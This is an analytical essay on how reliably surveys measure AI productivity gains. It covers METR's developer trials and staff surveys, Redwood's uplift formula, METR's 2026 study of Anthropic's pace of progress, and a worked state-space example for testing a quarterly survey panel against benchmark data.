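Productivity surveys ask staff how many times more productive AI makes them. Because the answer is a number, analysts don't have to guess each respondent's thresholds, as they do with the question about replacing a junior researcher. If answer categories were the main weakness of surveys, these answers should be much more reliable. For one small group, researchers have also measured the true effect and compared it with what the group's members believed.

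### A trial with 16 developers

Between February and June 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers described each task before they started it, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for it. The developers then recorded how long the task took. Because the choice was random, the average difference in time between the two sets of tasks can be attributed to AI.

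The developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), a result METR (2026) restates in an update on the research. Thomas Kwa of METR writes that the developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, so the gap between belief and measurement was about 40 percentage points.

A task that would take an hour without AI took 71 minutes on average with it. A developer who believes AI cut the time by 20% must think the task would otherwise have taken 89 minutes, about one and a half times the true figure. Developers can look up the 71 minutes, but they have to imagine the time without AI, and a more precise answer format doesn't make that easier.

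A constant percentage error would do little harm in a time series. If people always overstated the gain by half, a rise from 2× to 4× in their answers would still mean the true gain had doubled. But METR measured the error only once, and knows of no other study that has both surveyed and timed the same people on the same measure. Kwa attributes part of the error to inexperience with AI tools. If so, the error should shrink as people gain experience, and their answers would rise more slowly than the true gain.

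### Why METR could not simply repeat the trial

In August 2025 METR started a second trial with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first.

| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

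Both groups in the second trial seem to have worked faster with AI, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because more developers than before refused to take part in a study that made them do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI.

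For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI shortens seven of them to 57 minutes each and three to 12 minutes each, saving 28% of the total time. If the developer keeps the three tasks on which AI helps most out of the trial, the measured saving is 5%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent was running, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI. METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger than measured and that AI helped developers more than it had in early 2025, but it calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

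These trials become harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because people have more to lose by working without it. METR is considering shorter and better-paid trials, and trials in which it chooses the tasks. Choosing the tasks would stop developers from holding some back, but the tasks would no longer be their own work. Surveys don't require anyone to work without AI, which is a good reason to keep running them even though the first trial exposed a large error in self-reports.

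### Speed and value

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students. It asked them how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more useful AI made their work to themselves, their team or their managers (value). The median respondent reported a speed gain of 3×, but a value gain of 1.4× to 2×, depending on the question.

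Both answers can be right, because people use AI for things they would not have done without it. In the invented week below, a researcher runs experiments and builds a dashboard for her data. The last column gives value as the number of hours of ordinary experimental work, done without AI, that would be equally useful.

| | Hours with AI | Hours the same work would take without AI | Value in hours of ordinary work |
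|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 30 | 36 | 36 |
| Dashboard | 10 | 84 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 120 | 56 |

She did 120 hours' worth of tasks in 40 hours, a speed gain of 3×. But the value of her work was only 1.4 times that of the 40 hours of ordinary work she would have done without AI. On the experiments alone, which she would have run anyway, AI made her 1.2 times as fast. She could therefore correctly answer "How much more productive are you with AI?" with 3×, 1.4× or 1.2×. METR suspects that Anthropic's staff tend to give the highest figure.

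Even careful wording didn't remove the problem. One of METR's questions asked how many months the respondent would have needed without AI to produce last month's value, and another asked what fraction of that value they would have produced without it. Someone who answers "two months" to the first should answer "half" to the second, but respondents' answers were noticeably inconsistent. METR also examined the seven people who had claimed at least ten times the value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. It concluded for only one of the seven that agents really were doing an impressive amount of productive work, and even there it thought the gain was in speed or quantity.

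The sample was far from random. About 2% of the people METR emailed responded, while METR's staff and their contacts responded much more often. About 70% of participants were paid, $200 on average. People who use AI heavily may well have been more willing to respond, and they reported larger gains than others.

METR's staff gave lower value estimates than any other group. METR tentatively suggests that they knew about the 2025 trial and corrected for it. That would make their answers better, but it would also make such answers harder to compare over time. If the staff of an AI company read about the trial between two surveys, their answers could fall even if AI helped them more than before. This would be similar to the shifting standards that may affect V-Dem's experts, but with numerical estimates.

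As a simple safeguard against this, respondents also estimated their gain for the previous year and the next one. The medians were 1.3× for March 2025, 2× for March 2026 and 2.5× for March 2027. A respondent who has just settled on a meaning of "value" will probably use it for all three dates. But people may remember March 2025 poorly and assume that older models helped less. The forecast is easier to check, and METR wants to survey the same people again and compare their new answers with their predictions.

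Another way to estimate the value of AI is to ask employees what they would give up to keep it. METR's median respondent would have given up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because most of the benefit goes to the employer. OpenAI's question about giving up staff avoids that problem. If a team with agents and 60% of its people is as good as the full team without agents, each remaining person does the work of 1.67 people. That is far below the 3× speedup that METR's respondents reported, although the two groups are different and OpenAI asked only about losing the best agents.

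### From 2× to 12× at Anthropic

Anthropic has surveyed larger groups about productivity than about replacing junior researchers. In August 2025, 132 people took part, and in March 2026 about 130 answered a poll on Slack. The median respondent in March estimated that Mythos Preview quadrupled their output, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower and pointed to METR's findings.

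Together with other published figures, the answers seem to form a steep series.

| Survey | Respondents | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| System card before Mythos Preview | heavy users | median 2×, mean over 3× |
| March 2026 | about 130 staff, on Mythos Preview | median 4× |
| Mid-2026 | users of Mythos 5 | about 6× on average |
| October 2026 | users of the newest internal model | about 12× on average |

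The first row comes from a forum post by wunan that quotes a comment on the system card. The last two rows come from The Indian Express, which reports that the October figure was double the Mythos 5 figure.

At least part of the increase may have nothing to do with AI. In the first survey, a few very high answers raised the mean above 3×, while the median was 2×. If the March answers were similarly skewed, their mean would already have been about 6×, the same as the later average for Mythos 5. The people asked also changed from survey to survey. The doubling between Mythos 5 and the newest model is easier to believe because both figures are averages from the same company a few months apart, but it still depends on who had access to the newest model and chose to answer.

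In spring, nobody outside Anthropic could tell what the "4×" productivity figure meant. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, complained that the company had not said exactly what it had asked or how long people had spent on their answers. Redwood would most like to hear from employees who understand the possible meanings of "productivity" and have thought about them. METR recommends asking managers or people who study productivity professionally. Both approaches would make the sample less representative but improve the judgement behind the answers, which is reasonable if the aim is to estimate the productivity gain rather than to find out what staff believe.

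### From faster researchers to faster progress

A laboratory whose researchers work twice as fast won't necessarily improve its models twice as fast. Researchers need computing power for their experiments, and working faster doesn't shorten a month-long training run. Work that AI doesn't speed up also limits the overall gain. Someone who spends half the week coding, and codes ten times as fast with AI, finishes the same work in 55% of the time. That makes her about 1.8 times as fast, and even if coding took no time, she would only be twice as fast. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

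Redwood Research worked out what a true gain of 4× would mean for AI progress. It started from a demanding definition, under which a company has an uplift *U* of 4 if AI helps it as much as having all its technical employees do everything four times as fast. If *P* is the pace of AI progress compared with a company that doesn't use AI, Redwood's rough estimate is

$$P=\tfrac{2}{3}\,U^{0.55}+\tfrac{1}{3}$$

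The exponent is below 1 because experiments also need computing power, which doesn't grow just because people work faster. The final third is the share of progress that comes from larger training runs. In this model, that share doesn't depend on uplift. Redwood also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. The table shows the pace for several values of uplift.

| Uplift | Pace with exponent 0.3 | Pace with exponent 0.55 | Pace with exponent 0.7 |
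|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55× | 1.09× | 1.18× | 1.24× |
| 2× | 1.15× | 1.31× | 1.42× |
| 4× | 1.34× | 1.76× | 2.09× |
| 6× | 1.47× | 2.12× | 2.67× |
| 12× | 1.74× | 2.95× | 4.13× |

A true uplift of 4× would have made AI progress about 1.75 times as fast, close to the doubling that Anthropic had defined as a dramatic acceleration. Redwood thought this very unlikely and guessed that the true uplift was about 1.55×. If it had believed the 4× figure, its median estimate of the time until AI could fully automate coding would have shortened from four years to about 1.3.

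In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take "roughly an order of magnitude" more uplift than it observed, or about 40×. In Redwood's formula, 40× uplift would make progress more than five times as fast, and still more than twice as fast with the exponent 0.3. The two estimates can't both be right if they use "uplift" in the same sense. But Anthropic may have meant the uplift that staff report in a survey, in which case its estimate would mostly show how little it trusted that number.

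Kwa tried to estimate uplift without relying on anyone's opinion. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that AI helps with nothing else. In a standard economic model in which output depends on both coding and other work, the uplift is then

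$$U=8^{0.5}\approx 2.8$$

The uplift comes out close to 2.8× whether or not code can easily substitute for other work. If it can't, researchers spend less of their time coding, so AI must have made coding much faster for the amount of code to grow eightfold. If it can, they spend more time coding, so a smaller speedup is enough to produce the same growth.

The quality of the code matters more. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has become wordier by a factor of 1.83, the middle estimate, its useful output has grown only 4.4-fold, and the uplift is about 2×. Researchers may also write some programs only because it is now easy. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5×, though others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. His figure is well above Redwood's guess and well below the 4× that Anthropic's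 staff had reported a few months earlier. The developers in METR's trial, in early 2025, thought AI saved them time when it didn't, and their estimates were off by a factor of about 1.5. Dividing 4 by 1.5 gives 2.7, but Anthropic's staff a year later may not have been wrong by the same factor.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's November 2026 study had much better data than any of these calculations. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free for the work. According to passages from METR's report that Zvi quotes, Anthropic provided test results for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staff numbers, records of code and spending on AI agents,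 internal surveys of uplift by team, and about 15 interviews. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it thought too sensitive.

METR measured progress mainly with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic calculates it partly from its own unpublished tests, so its scores cannot be compared with those on the public index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen an estimated 1.9 times as fast as before. METR concluded that Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate.

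The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around this estimate covers only part of the uncertainty. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the factor ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other developers' models. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's two possible explanations for the 1.4 are that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. If the first is right, and Anthropic progressed 25% faster in the earlier period than the index shows, the main estimate would drop from 1.9 to 1.5.

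The factor, like any claim about acceleration, also depends on the index's scale. Epoch AI's public index gives less support for a sudden change. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noted that outside estimates put Mythos Preview on that index's existing trend. He thought at the time that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress much.

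METR's overall judgement allows for more uncertainty than the interval. METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

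uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's report, lists reasons why the estimate could be wrong in either direction. It may be too high because the index consists of tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic made unusually slow progress between 2023 and 2025. It may be too low because some growth rates had risen further shortly before the study ended, and because the index has sometimes understated how much a model's practical effects grew. Most of the METR staff on the project arrived at a factor of about two, but they still disagreed among themselves.

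### Does the agreement validate the surveys?

METR concluded that staff reports were consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress, though it found the answers hard to interpret. This is still the closest anyone has come to checking AI researchers' reports against measured progress at the same company.

Redwood's formula suggests that the check was easy to pass. With the middle exponent, an uplift of 2× gives a pace of 1.31× and an uplift of 12× gives 2.95×, both within METR's range of 1.3 to 3 for the true acceleration. An analyst could therefore have called any staff answer between 2× and 12× consistent with METR's estimate. Only answers near 1× or far above 12× would have clearly conflicted with it.

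The calculation also works in reverse. If AI caused 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it alone raised the pace to 1.72×, which would take an uplift of about 3.8×. The ends of the confidence interval, 1.5 and 2.8, correspond to uplifts of about 2.4× and 8×. The 3.8× is close to the 4× from March 2026, but the October answer of 12× is above the whole range. Staff may have exaggerated in October, or their uplift may have risen during the year, since the index estimate covers twelve months and the newest model was available only at the end. The earlier period is also an imperfect baseline, because Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI then.

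A better test would compare changes over several dates, because any two rising series will seem to agree a little, whatever causes them to rise. According to the formula, the rise from 4× in March to 12× in October should have raised the pace of progress from 1.76× to 2.95×. If the index showed a similar change between those months, the survey would have tracked something real. But the public figures give just one average for the year, and even Anthropic's full data might not be enough, since there were only three or four new models in that time.

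The respondents' answers may not be independent of the index. Anthropic's researchers can see how well the newest model does on internal tests, and someone who has just seen a large jump may report a large productivity gain without having noticed one at work. The survey would then agree with the index without adding information. METR's personal interviews have an advantage here because the interviewers could ask for examples and follow up on them. The interviewees said that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people rather than by making contributions of its own, which is more useful to know than another estimate of how many times faster they worked.

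METR's estimate has probably done more to change outsiders' minds than the surveys did. Kwa credits Ryan Greenblatt with the formula for converting uplift into faster research. Zvi writes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15× to 1.3× this year. That forecast corresponds to an uplift of up to 2×, and it now looks too low. The 4× that Redwood found hard to believe may have been more accurate than its own guess of 1.55×, although the index can't show what the uplift was in March.

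### What the redactions conceal

Anthropic redacted parts of a report of about 100 pages. METR could say that its conclusions depended on the redacted material, but could not publish that material. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal.

In a statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defends the redactions. He argues that details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and could be "a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the risks that worry METR. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. His argument is plausible for training methods but much weaker for the details Redwood had asked for in spring, such as the wording of a survey question and how long people took to answer it, since neither would help a competitor build a better model.

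Anthropic also has a lot at stake in how outsiders see its progress. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the company was planning to go public later in November. Investors might welcome rapid progress, but regulators might see it as a danger, so the planned listing alone doesn't show whether Anthropic would prefer a high estimate or a low one.

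Anthropic's August risk report shows why outsiders want to see the evidence itself. In the public version, Anthropic put the speedup below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic considered it plausible that the true factor was higher but thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

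Anthropic had thus reported only which side of 2 the number fell on. A reader of the public report could not distinguish 1.97 from 1.3, just as METR could not distinguish a 45% chance from a 1% chance in the survey about Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main study, agrees with Anthropic that the models of July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL quotes METR as saying that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration under way.

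Zvi would have preferred fewer redactions, but was glad to have the study on these terms. He also supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A less drastic option would be to let a second organisation see the same evidence and publish its own estimate. If that estimate were also about two, and the organisation didn't know METR's result, readers would have more reason to trust the figure, even if Anthropic redacted both reports.

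### Benchmarks and real work

None of these benchmark figures would convince Ramez Naam, because OpenAI's agents rarely succeed on the company's own research tasks. If benchmarks overstate how well AI does real work as much as he thinks, Anthropic's index might rise twice as fast while its researchers gained much less, since they work on problems that no automatic test can grade.

METR concedes part of this, limiting its conclusion to well-specified tasks and saying it is unsure how the acceleration carries over to broader ones. The lower estimates of value in its survey of 349 workers also suggest that people do many tasks faster without getting much more out of them.

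But a low success rate at one date is evidence of how capable AI is, not of how fast it is improving. Suppose a model's time horizon in real work is always a fifth of its horizon on benchmarks. When the benchmark horizon doubles from 10 hours to 20, the real-work horizon doubles from 2 hours to 4. Someone who looked only at real work would see much weaker AI, but the horizon would double just as often, so they would see the same acceleration. Naam's objection would count against the acceleration if the ratio were falling, because performance on benchmarks would then be improving faster than performance in real work.

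An AI company could find this out by giving each new model the same set of the company's past research tasks and having researchers judge the results without knowing which model produced them. If success on these tasks rose more slowly after October 2025 than the benchmark index implied, Naam would have a strong case.

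## A worked example of building and testing a progress series

METR had only one full-year average to compare with Anthropic's staff surveys. A panel that answered the same question every quarter would give analysts more to compare. The following example uses an invented panel and real benchmark figures.

At the end of each quarter, twenty researchers say whether that quarter's gain in AI capability was smaller than the previous quarter's, about equal, or larger. They are asked to think in doublings of task length, because the ECI is close to a logarithm of the time horizon. In the first quarter, four people answer "smaller", twelve "equal" and four "larger".

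### From answers to speed to level

Carlson and Parkin's formulas turn each quarter's shares into an average change in speed, in units of the threshold *d*. The calculation starts from a speed of 3.75 ECI points a quarter and adds each change to the previous speed to get the new one. The sum of the speeds is the total gain.

| Quarter | Smaller / equal / larger | Mean change | Speed, *d* = 0.5 | Total gain, *d* = 0.5 | Speed, *d* = 1 | Total gain, *d* = 1 |
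|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 / 60 / 20 | 0 | 3.75 | 3.8 | 3.75 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 10 / 60 / 30 | 0.42*d* | 3.96 | 7.7 | 4.17 | 7.9 |
| 3 | 10 / 50 / 40 | 0.67*d* | 4.29 | 12.0 | 4.84 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 20 / 60 / 20 | 0 | 4.29 | 16.3 | 4.84 | 17.6 |

The answers in the first and last quarters are identical, although progress is faster in the last. At a steady 3.75 points a quarter, the year's gain would have been 15 points, and the acceleration added 2.6*d*, which is 1.3 points if *d* is 0.5 and 2.6 points if *d* is 1.

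With only twenty respondents, the 95% margin of error on this extra gain is about ±3.2*d*, so there may have been no acceleration. If a hundred people had given answers in the same proportions, the margin would be ±1.4*d*. Both margins assume that respondents make independent errors.

### Finding the starting speed and the threshold

The answers don't give the starting speed or *d*, so both have to come from a benchmark. Epoch AI publishes dated ECI scores, which can be used to calculate how much the best public score rose each quarter. The series below starts with the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

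| Quarter | Best model so far | ECI | Gain | Change in gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | o1-mini | 136.64 | 6.64 | +3.15 |
| Q4 2024 | o1 | 142.67 | 6.03 | −0.61 |
| Q1 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 144.63 | 1.96 | −4.07 |
| Q2 2025 | o3-pro | 147.51 | 2.88 | +0.92 |
| Q3 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.00 | 2.49 | −0.39 |
| Q4 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.07 | 5.07 | +2.58 |
| Q1 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.55 | 3.48 | −1.59 |
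| Q2 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.48 | 3.93 | +0.45 |

From the end of September 2024 to the end of June 2026, the average gain was 3.7 points a quarter, so 3.75 is a reasonable starting speed. Epoch AI's trend line is slightly flatter, at 14 points a year, or 3.5 a quarter.

The threshold is harder to find because the last column averages less than 0.1 points, and Breitung showed that Carlson and Parkin's scaling becomes very imprecise so close to zero. The average is this small because the ECI rose in a nearly straight line.

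An analyst could instead choose the *d* that makes the invented panel's total match the benchmark. If the ECI rose by 17 points in that year, *d* would be 0.77, since 15 + 2.6 × 0.77 = 17. But each one-point error in the benchmark shifts *d* by almost 0.4, and a rise of 15 points would make *d* zero. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for recent top models extend about three points on each side.

Numerical answer categories like those in Japan's consumer survey would be safer, but respondents would then need to know roughly how large both gains were, which is hard for someone who has just spent the quarter working on one model.

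### How errors build up

Suppose one of the twenty respondents is an enthusiast who answers "larger" every quarter when the correct answer is "smaller". A quarter that should have come out at 20/60/20 then comes out at 15/60/25, and the formula gives a mean of 0.21*d* instead of zero, or about 0.2 points if *d* is 1.

| After | Speed too high by | Level too high by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 wave | 0.2 | 0.2 |
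| 4 waves | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 8 waves | 1.6 | 7.2 |

After eight waves at a true speed of 3.75, the level should have risen by 30 points, but the series rises by 37.2. The error in the speed grows in proportion to the number of waves, while the error in the level grows roughly with the square of that number.

Random errors do less damage because some of them cancel out. If each wave's estimate has an independent standard error of 0.2 points, the standard error after eight waves is about 0.6 for the speed and 2.9 for the level.

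### The state-space version

A **state-space model** describes how a hidden quantity moves over time and how each observation depends on it. It can combine the survey with occasional benchmark readings and keep track of how uncertain the result is. For the panel, with *s* as the speed and *C* as the level, it could look like this:

$$s_t=s_{t-1}+w_t,\qquad w_t\sim N(0,q^2)$$

$$C_t=C_{t-1}+s_t$$

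$$\Pr(\text{smaller})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{-d-\beta-w_t}{\sigma}\right),\qquad \Pr(\text{larger})=1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{d-\beta-w_t}{\sigma}\right)$$

$$B_t=C_t+v_t,\qquad v_t\sim N(0,r^2)$$

The first line makes the speed a random walk, so it changes only by a random amount *w*, which is the acceleration that the panel judges. The value of *q* sets how large these changes typically are, and therefore how far a surprising survey moves the estimate. In the third quarter, twenty respondents give a mean of 0.67 points if *d* is 1, with a standard error of 0.34. If *q* is 0.3, the model treats most of that as noise and uses about 0.29. Doing the same in the second quarter lowers the year's total from 17.6 to about 16.2 points. If *q* is 2, the model uses nearly all of the 0.67.

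The ECI table isn't enough to determine which value of *q* is right. The changes in the last column have a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but much of that may come from release dates and measurement error. An analyst who sets *q* too low will miss a sudden jump, as V-Dem did when it smoothed its ratings of Germany.

The second line adds up the speeds, as in the table. The third is the ordered probit, where σ is the spread of respondents' perceptions and β is a bias they share. Carlson and Parkin estimated a new spread for every survey. If σ is the same every quarter, the model has fewer unknowns than answer shares, so a poor fit can show that something is wrong. In the invented data, the separately estimated spreads lie between 1.1*d* and 1.3*d*, and one common value fits well.

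The answers depend only on the sum of β and *w*, so the survey can't be used to tell a biased panel from real acceleration or to express *d* in ECI points. Doing either requires the fourth line, in which a benchmark reading *B* equals the true level plus an error of typical size *r*. This line doesn't apply to quarters without a reading.

Take the panel with the enthusiast after eight waves. Suppose the analyst has left β out and assumes only random errors of 0.2 points per wave. Then a benchmark reading arrives that happens to be exactly right, and its standard error *r* is 1.6. The model compares that with its own standard error of 2.9 for the level:

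$$\frac{2.9^2}{2.9^2+1.6^2}\approx 0.76$$

It therefore lowers the level by 5.5 points, which is 76% of the 7.2-point gap. It also lowers the speed by about 1.0, because a level that is too high suggests that the estimated speeds were too high as well. The remaining errors are 1.7 points in the level and 0.6 in the speed.

Without another reading, the estimated level would be about 6 points too high again a year later, because the enthusiast is still on the panel. If the model includes β, an analyst can use several readings over the years to estimate the bias and subtract it. But estimating *d*, β and *q* all from a handful of benchmark readings isn't realistic, so the analyst would have to fix at least one of them by assumption. The problem is worse for a company's unreleased models, because outsiders have no readings for them.

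### Testing on changes

Comparing the survey's level with the ECI would be a poor test, because two series that rise steadily will correlate even if they are unrelated. Statisticians call this a **spurious correlation**. For example, a panel that answered 20/60/20 every quarter would contribute no information, but the calculation would still produce a level that rises by 3.75 points a quarter. Over the eight quarters in the ECI table, this straight line has a correlation of 0.99 with the ECI.

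A meaningful test compares the survey's mean for each quarter with the change in the ECI's gain (the last column of the table). The panel with constant answers would fail this test because its mean never varies.

But the benchmark is also weakest here. Epoch AI dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to March 31, 2025. If Google had released it one day later, the gain would have been 0 in the first quarter and 4.84 in the second, instead of 1.96 and 2.88. Researchers who had watched steady progress in their lab might reasonably answer "equal" in both quarters and still appear wrong.

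Measurement error is also large. For the second quarter of 2026, the change in the gain is +0.45. If the errors in the three scores involved were independent, Epoch AI's intervals would imply a 90% margin of about ±6 points. They probably aren't independent, because the models share many benchmarks, so the real margin should be smaller. Still, a good panel could easily disagree with the benchmark in a single quarter. Half-yearly comparisons would be less sensitive to both problems, but would take twice as long to accumulate.

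### Why five waves are not enough

Suppose the survey's means and the benchmark's changes have a correlation of 0.8 after five waves. This is weak evidence that the two are related, because the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.28 to 0.99. Two unrelated series of five values each have a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5 in 39% of cases.

If the true correlation were 0.5, researchers would need about 29 waves, or more than seven years of quarterly surveys, to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% level. Even a true correlation of 0.8 would take about ten waves. Monthly surveys would give less than twelve times as much information as yearly ones, because new top models come out only every few months.

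Ho and colleagues had the same problem with benchmarks. Scores on FrontierMath predicted METR's time horizons with an R² of 0.97, compared with 0.85 for their own combined index. They warned that the higher figure might be due only to the small sample, since about ten models had both measurements. They left 20 of their 38 benchmarks out of this comparison because fewer than five models had both a score on the benchmark and a time horizon.

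Asking about several models in each wave would give more data per quarter. If twenty people compare ten models, an analyst can check whether their rankings match the ECI ranking. This helps test whether the panel can tell better models from worse ones, but not whether it notices acceleration.

### Forecasts and dated surprises

Another test is to estimate the model's unknowns from the first survey waves, hold them fixed, and predict the benchmark gains in later quarters. Otherwise the analyst can adjust *d*, β and *q* until the series fits, and a good fit then proves little.

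The predictions also have to be more accurate than simple rules that need no survey. For the eight quarters in the table, predicting a gain of 3.75 every time would have missed by an average of 1.4 points, and predicting the previous quarter's gain would have missed by 1.7. The first rule has an unfair advantage because 3.75 is the average gain over those quarters, which nobody knew beforehand. But if the survey predictions are no more accurate than the second rule, the survey isn't worth twenty researchers' time.

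Analysts can also choose some surprising events with known dates and check whether the answers moved at the right time. They should write down the dates before looking at the answers, or they will find an event to explain every bump. With the first reasoning models, for example, a panel that tracked the ECI should have answered "larger" in September 2024, roughly "equal" in December, and "smaller" in March 2025.

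The return to normal is as important as the surprise, but people may well notice a leap more readily than its absence three months later. If this panel had fully reported the increase but only half of the later decrease of 4.07, its series would have stayed about 2 points a quarter too high from then on, overstating progress by about 8 points a year.

A surprising model can also reflect real progress without starting an acceleration. Todd gives several explanations for the jump with Mythos Preview. Anthropic had been behind on the ECI and may have caught up, or it may have used an unusually large amount of computing power, which brings later progress forward but can't be sustained. A panel could report the jump correctly in all of these cases, and only its answers over the following quarters would help distinguish them.

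The survey would be most valuable if it showed an acceleration before the benchmarks did. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, their benchmark method usually detected a doubling of speed within two to three months, provided that all models accelerated and the noise was moderate. A quarterly panel is therefore unlikely to be much faster. The panel might be more useful for confirming alarms from the benchmark method, whose false alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. If the benchmark method gives a false alarm 38% of the time, the panel does so 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, both will give a false alarm together about 8% of the time. However, their errors may not be independent.

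### When respondents have read the benchmarks

Respondents who have seen the latest ECI chart may also copy its errors. If a faulty benchmark makes a new model look two points better than it is, and the panel therefore reports a larger gain, the error appears in both the ECI and the survey.

The state-space model makes this worse because it assumes that the two sources have independent errors. Two independent readings, each with a standard error of 1.6 points, would have a combined standard error of 1.1. If the second reading just repeats the first, the true standard error is still 1.6, so the model's figure of 1.1 is too low.

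Surveying people before the results come out would avoid most of the problem. Anthropic provides an opportunity to do this, because Sam McCandlish promised in his November statement in ETV Bharat that the company would release its own analysis of its speed of progress within weeks. If somebody surveyed half of the staff before publication and the other half afterwards, the difference between the two groups' answers would show how much the report influences them. The influence of an internal benchmark that staff see every day would be harder to avoid.

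Researchers can also test whether the survey contains information that the benchmark doesn't. They would predict next quarter's benchmark gain from the current benchmark results alone, then add the survey answers and see whether the predictions improve. The answers might improve the predictions if respondents have noticed, for example, that a model is better at finding bugs than its scores suggest, but they can't if respondents only repeat the benchmark results.

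### Predicting models before their release

The most convincing test would use models that only staff have seen, such as the three unreleased Claude models that METR learned of. Each staff member who had used a model could predict how far above the best public model it would score. An outside organisation would keep the dated predictions sealed until the company released the model and Epoch AI published its score.

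The staff would have to beat the public trend, which already predicts most of a new model's score. They should also beat the company's internal tests, since otherwise the company could just publish those. Some of the data for this comparison exists. According to passages that Zvi quotes, Anthropic gave METR forecasts of a future model's metrics as well as the internal test scores. But three models from one company can't settle the question, for the same reason that five waves can't.

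Companies also choose which models to release, and they may train a model further before releasing it. If they never release the disappointing ones, outsiders can't check the staff's answers about those models, and the staff will look too pessimistic or too optimistic depending on which models remain. The Indian Express mentions one model from 2022 that Anthropic still had not released when METR examined its data. An evaluator with access would have to test such models inside the company.

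That may become easier. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic has said it is giving six METR employees "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. It also quotes a sceptic who complains that METR's public report on Anthropic "is missing too much". Sealed predictions would answer only part of that complaint, but a company could publish them without revealing how it trains its models. Critics who think METR depends too much on Anthropic's cooperation would probably prefer someone else to keep the answers.

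### Panels that could supply the data

The company Q16 PBC has just started Frontier Watch, a quarterly assessment of global AI capability by a volunteer panel. Panelists spend perhaps a few hours per quarter. The company scheduled the first full cycle for October 1–31, 2026, after a practice round in September, and no results from that cycle appear to be public yet.

Caruso (2026), in *Frontier Watch*, describes the index that the panel feeds into. The index runs from 0 to 1, and a score is the share of the distance to superintelligence already covered, with 1 as the threshold. Respondents score the frontier separately so they don't influence each other, and the company publishes the median and the spread once at least ten qualified people have answered.

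These are sensible rules, and the quarterly schedule would suit the method. But respondents have to estimate a fraction of a distance, so the index has the same weakness as Hanson's question. Caruso concedes that the endpoint isn't precisely defined. With ten respondents, the 95% confidence interval for the median runs from about the second-lowest answer to the second-highest, so the survey probably won't detect any change within one quarter.

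The published index also combines expert judgement with measured signals of AI capability, so comparing it with the ECI would be partly circular. To make that comparison, researchers would need the experts' answers alone. One of the index's five main components is infrastructure and computing power, which can grow without any new model. The company never publishes individual scores, so outsiders couldn't estimate each person's thresholds or see whether the same people answered twice.

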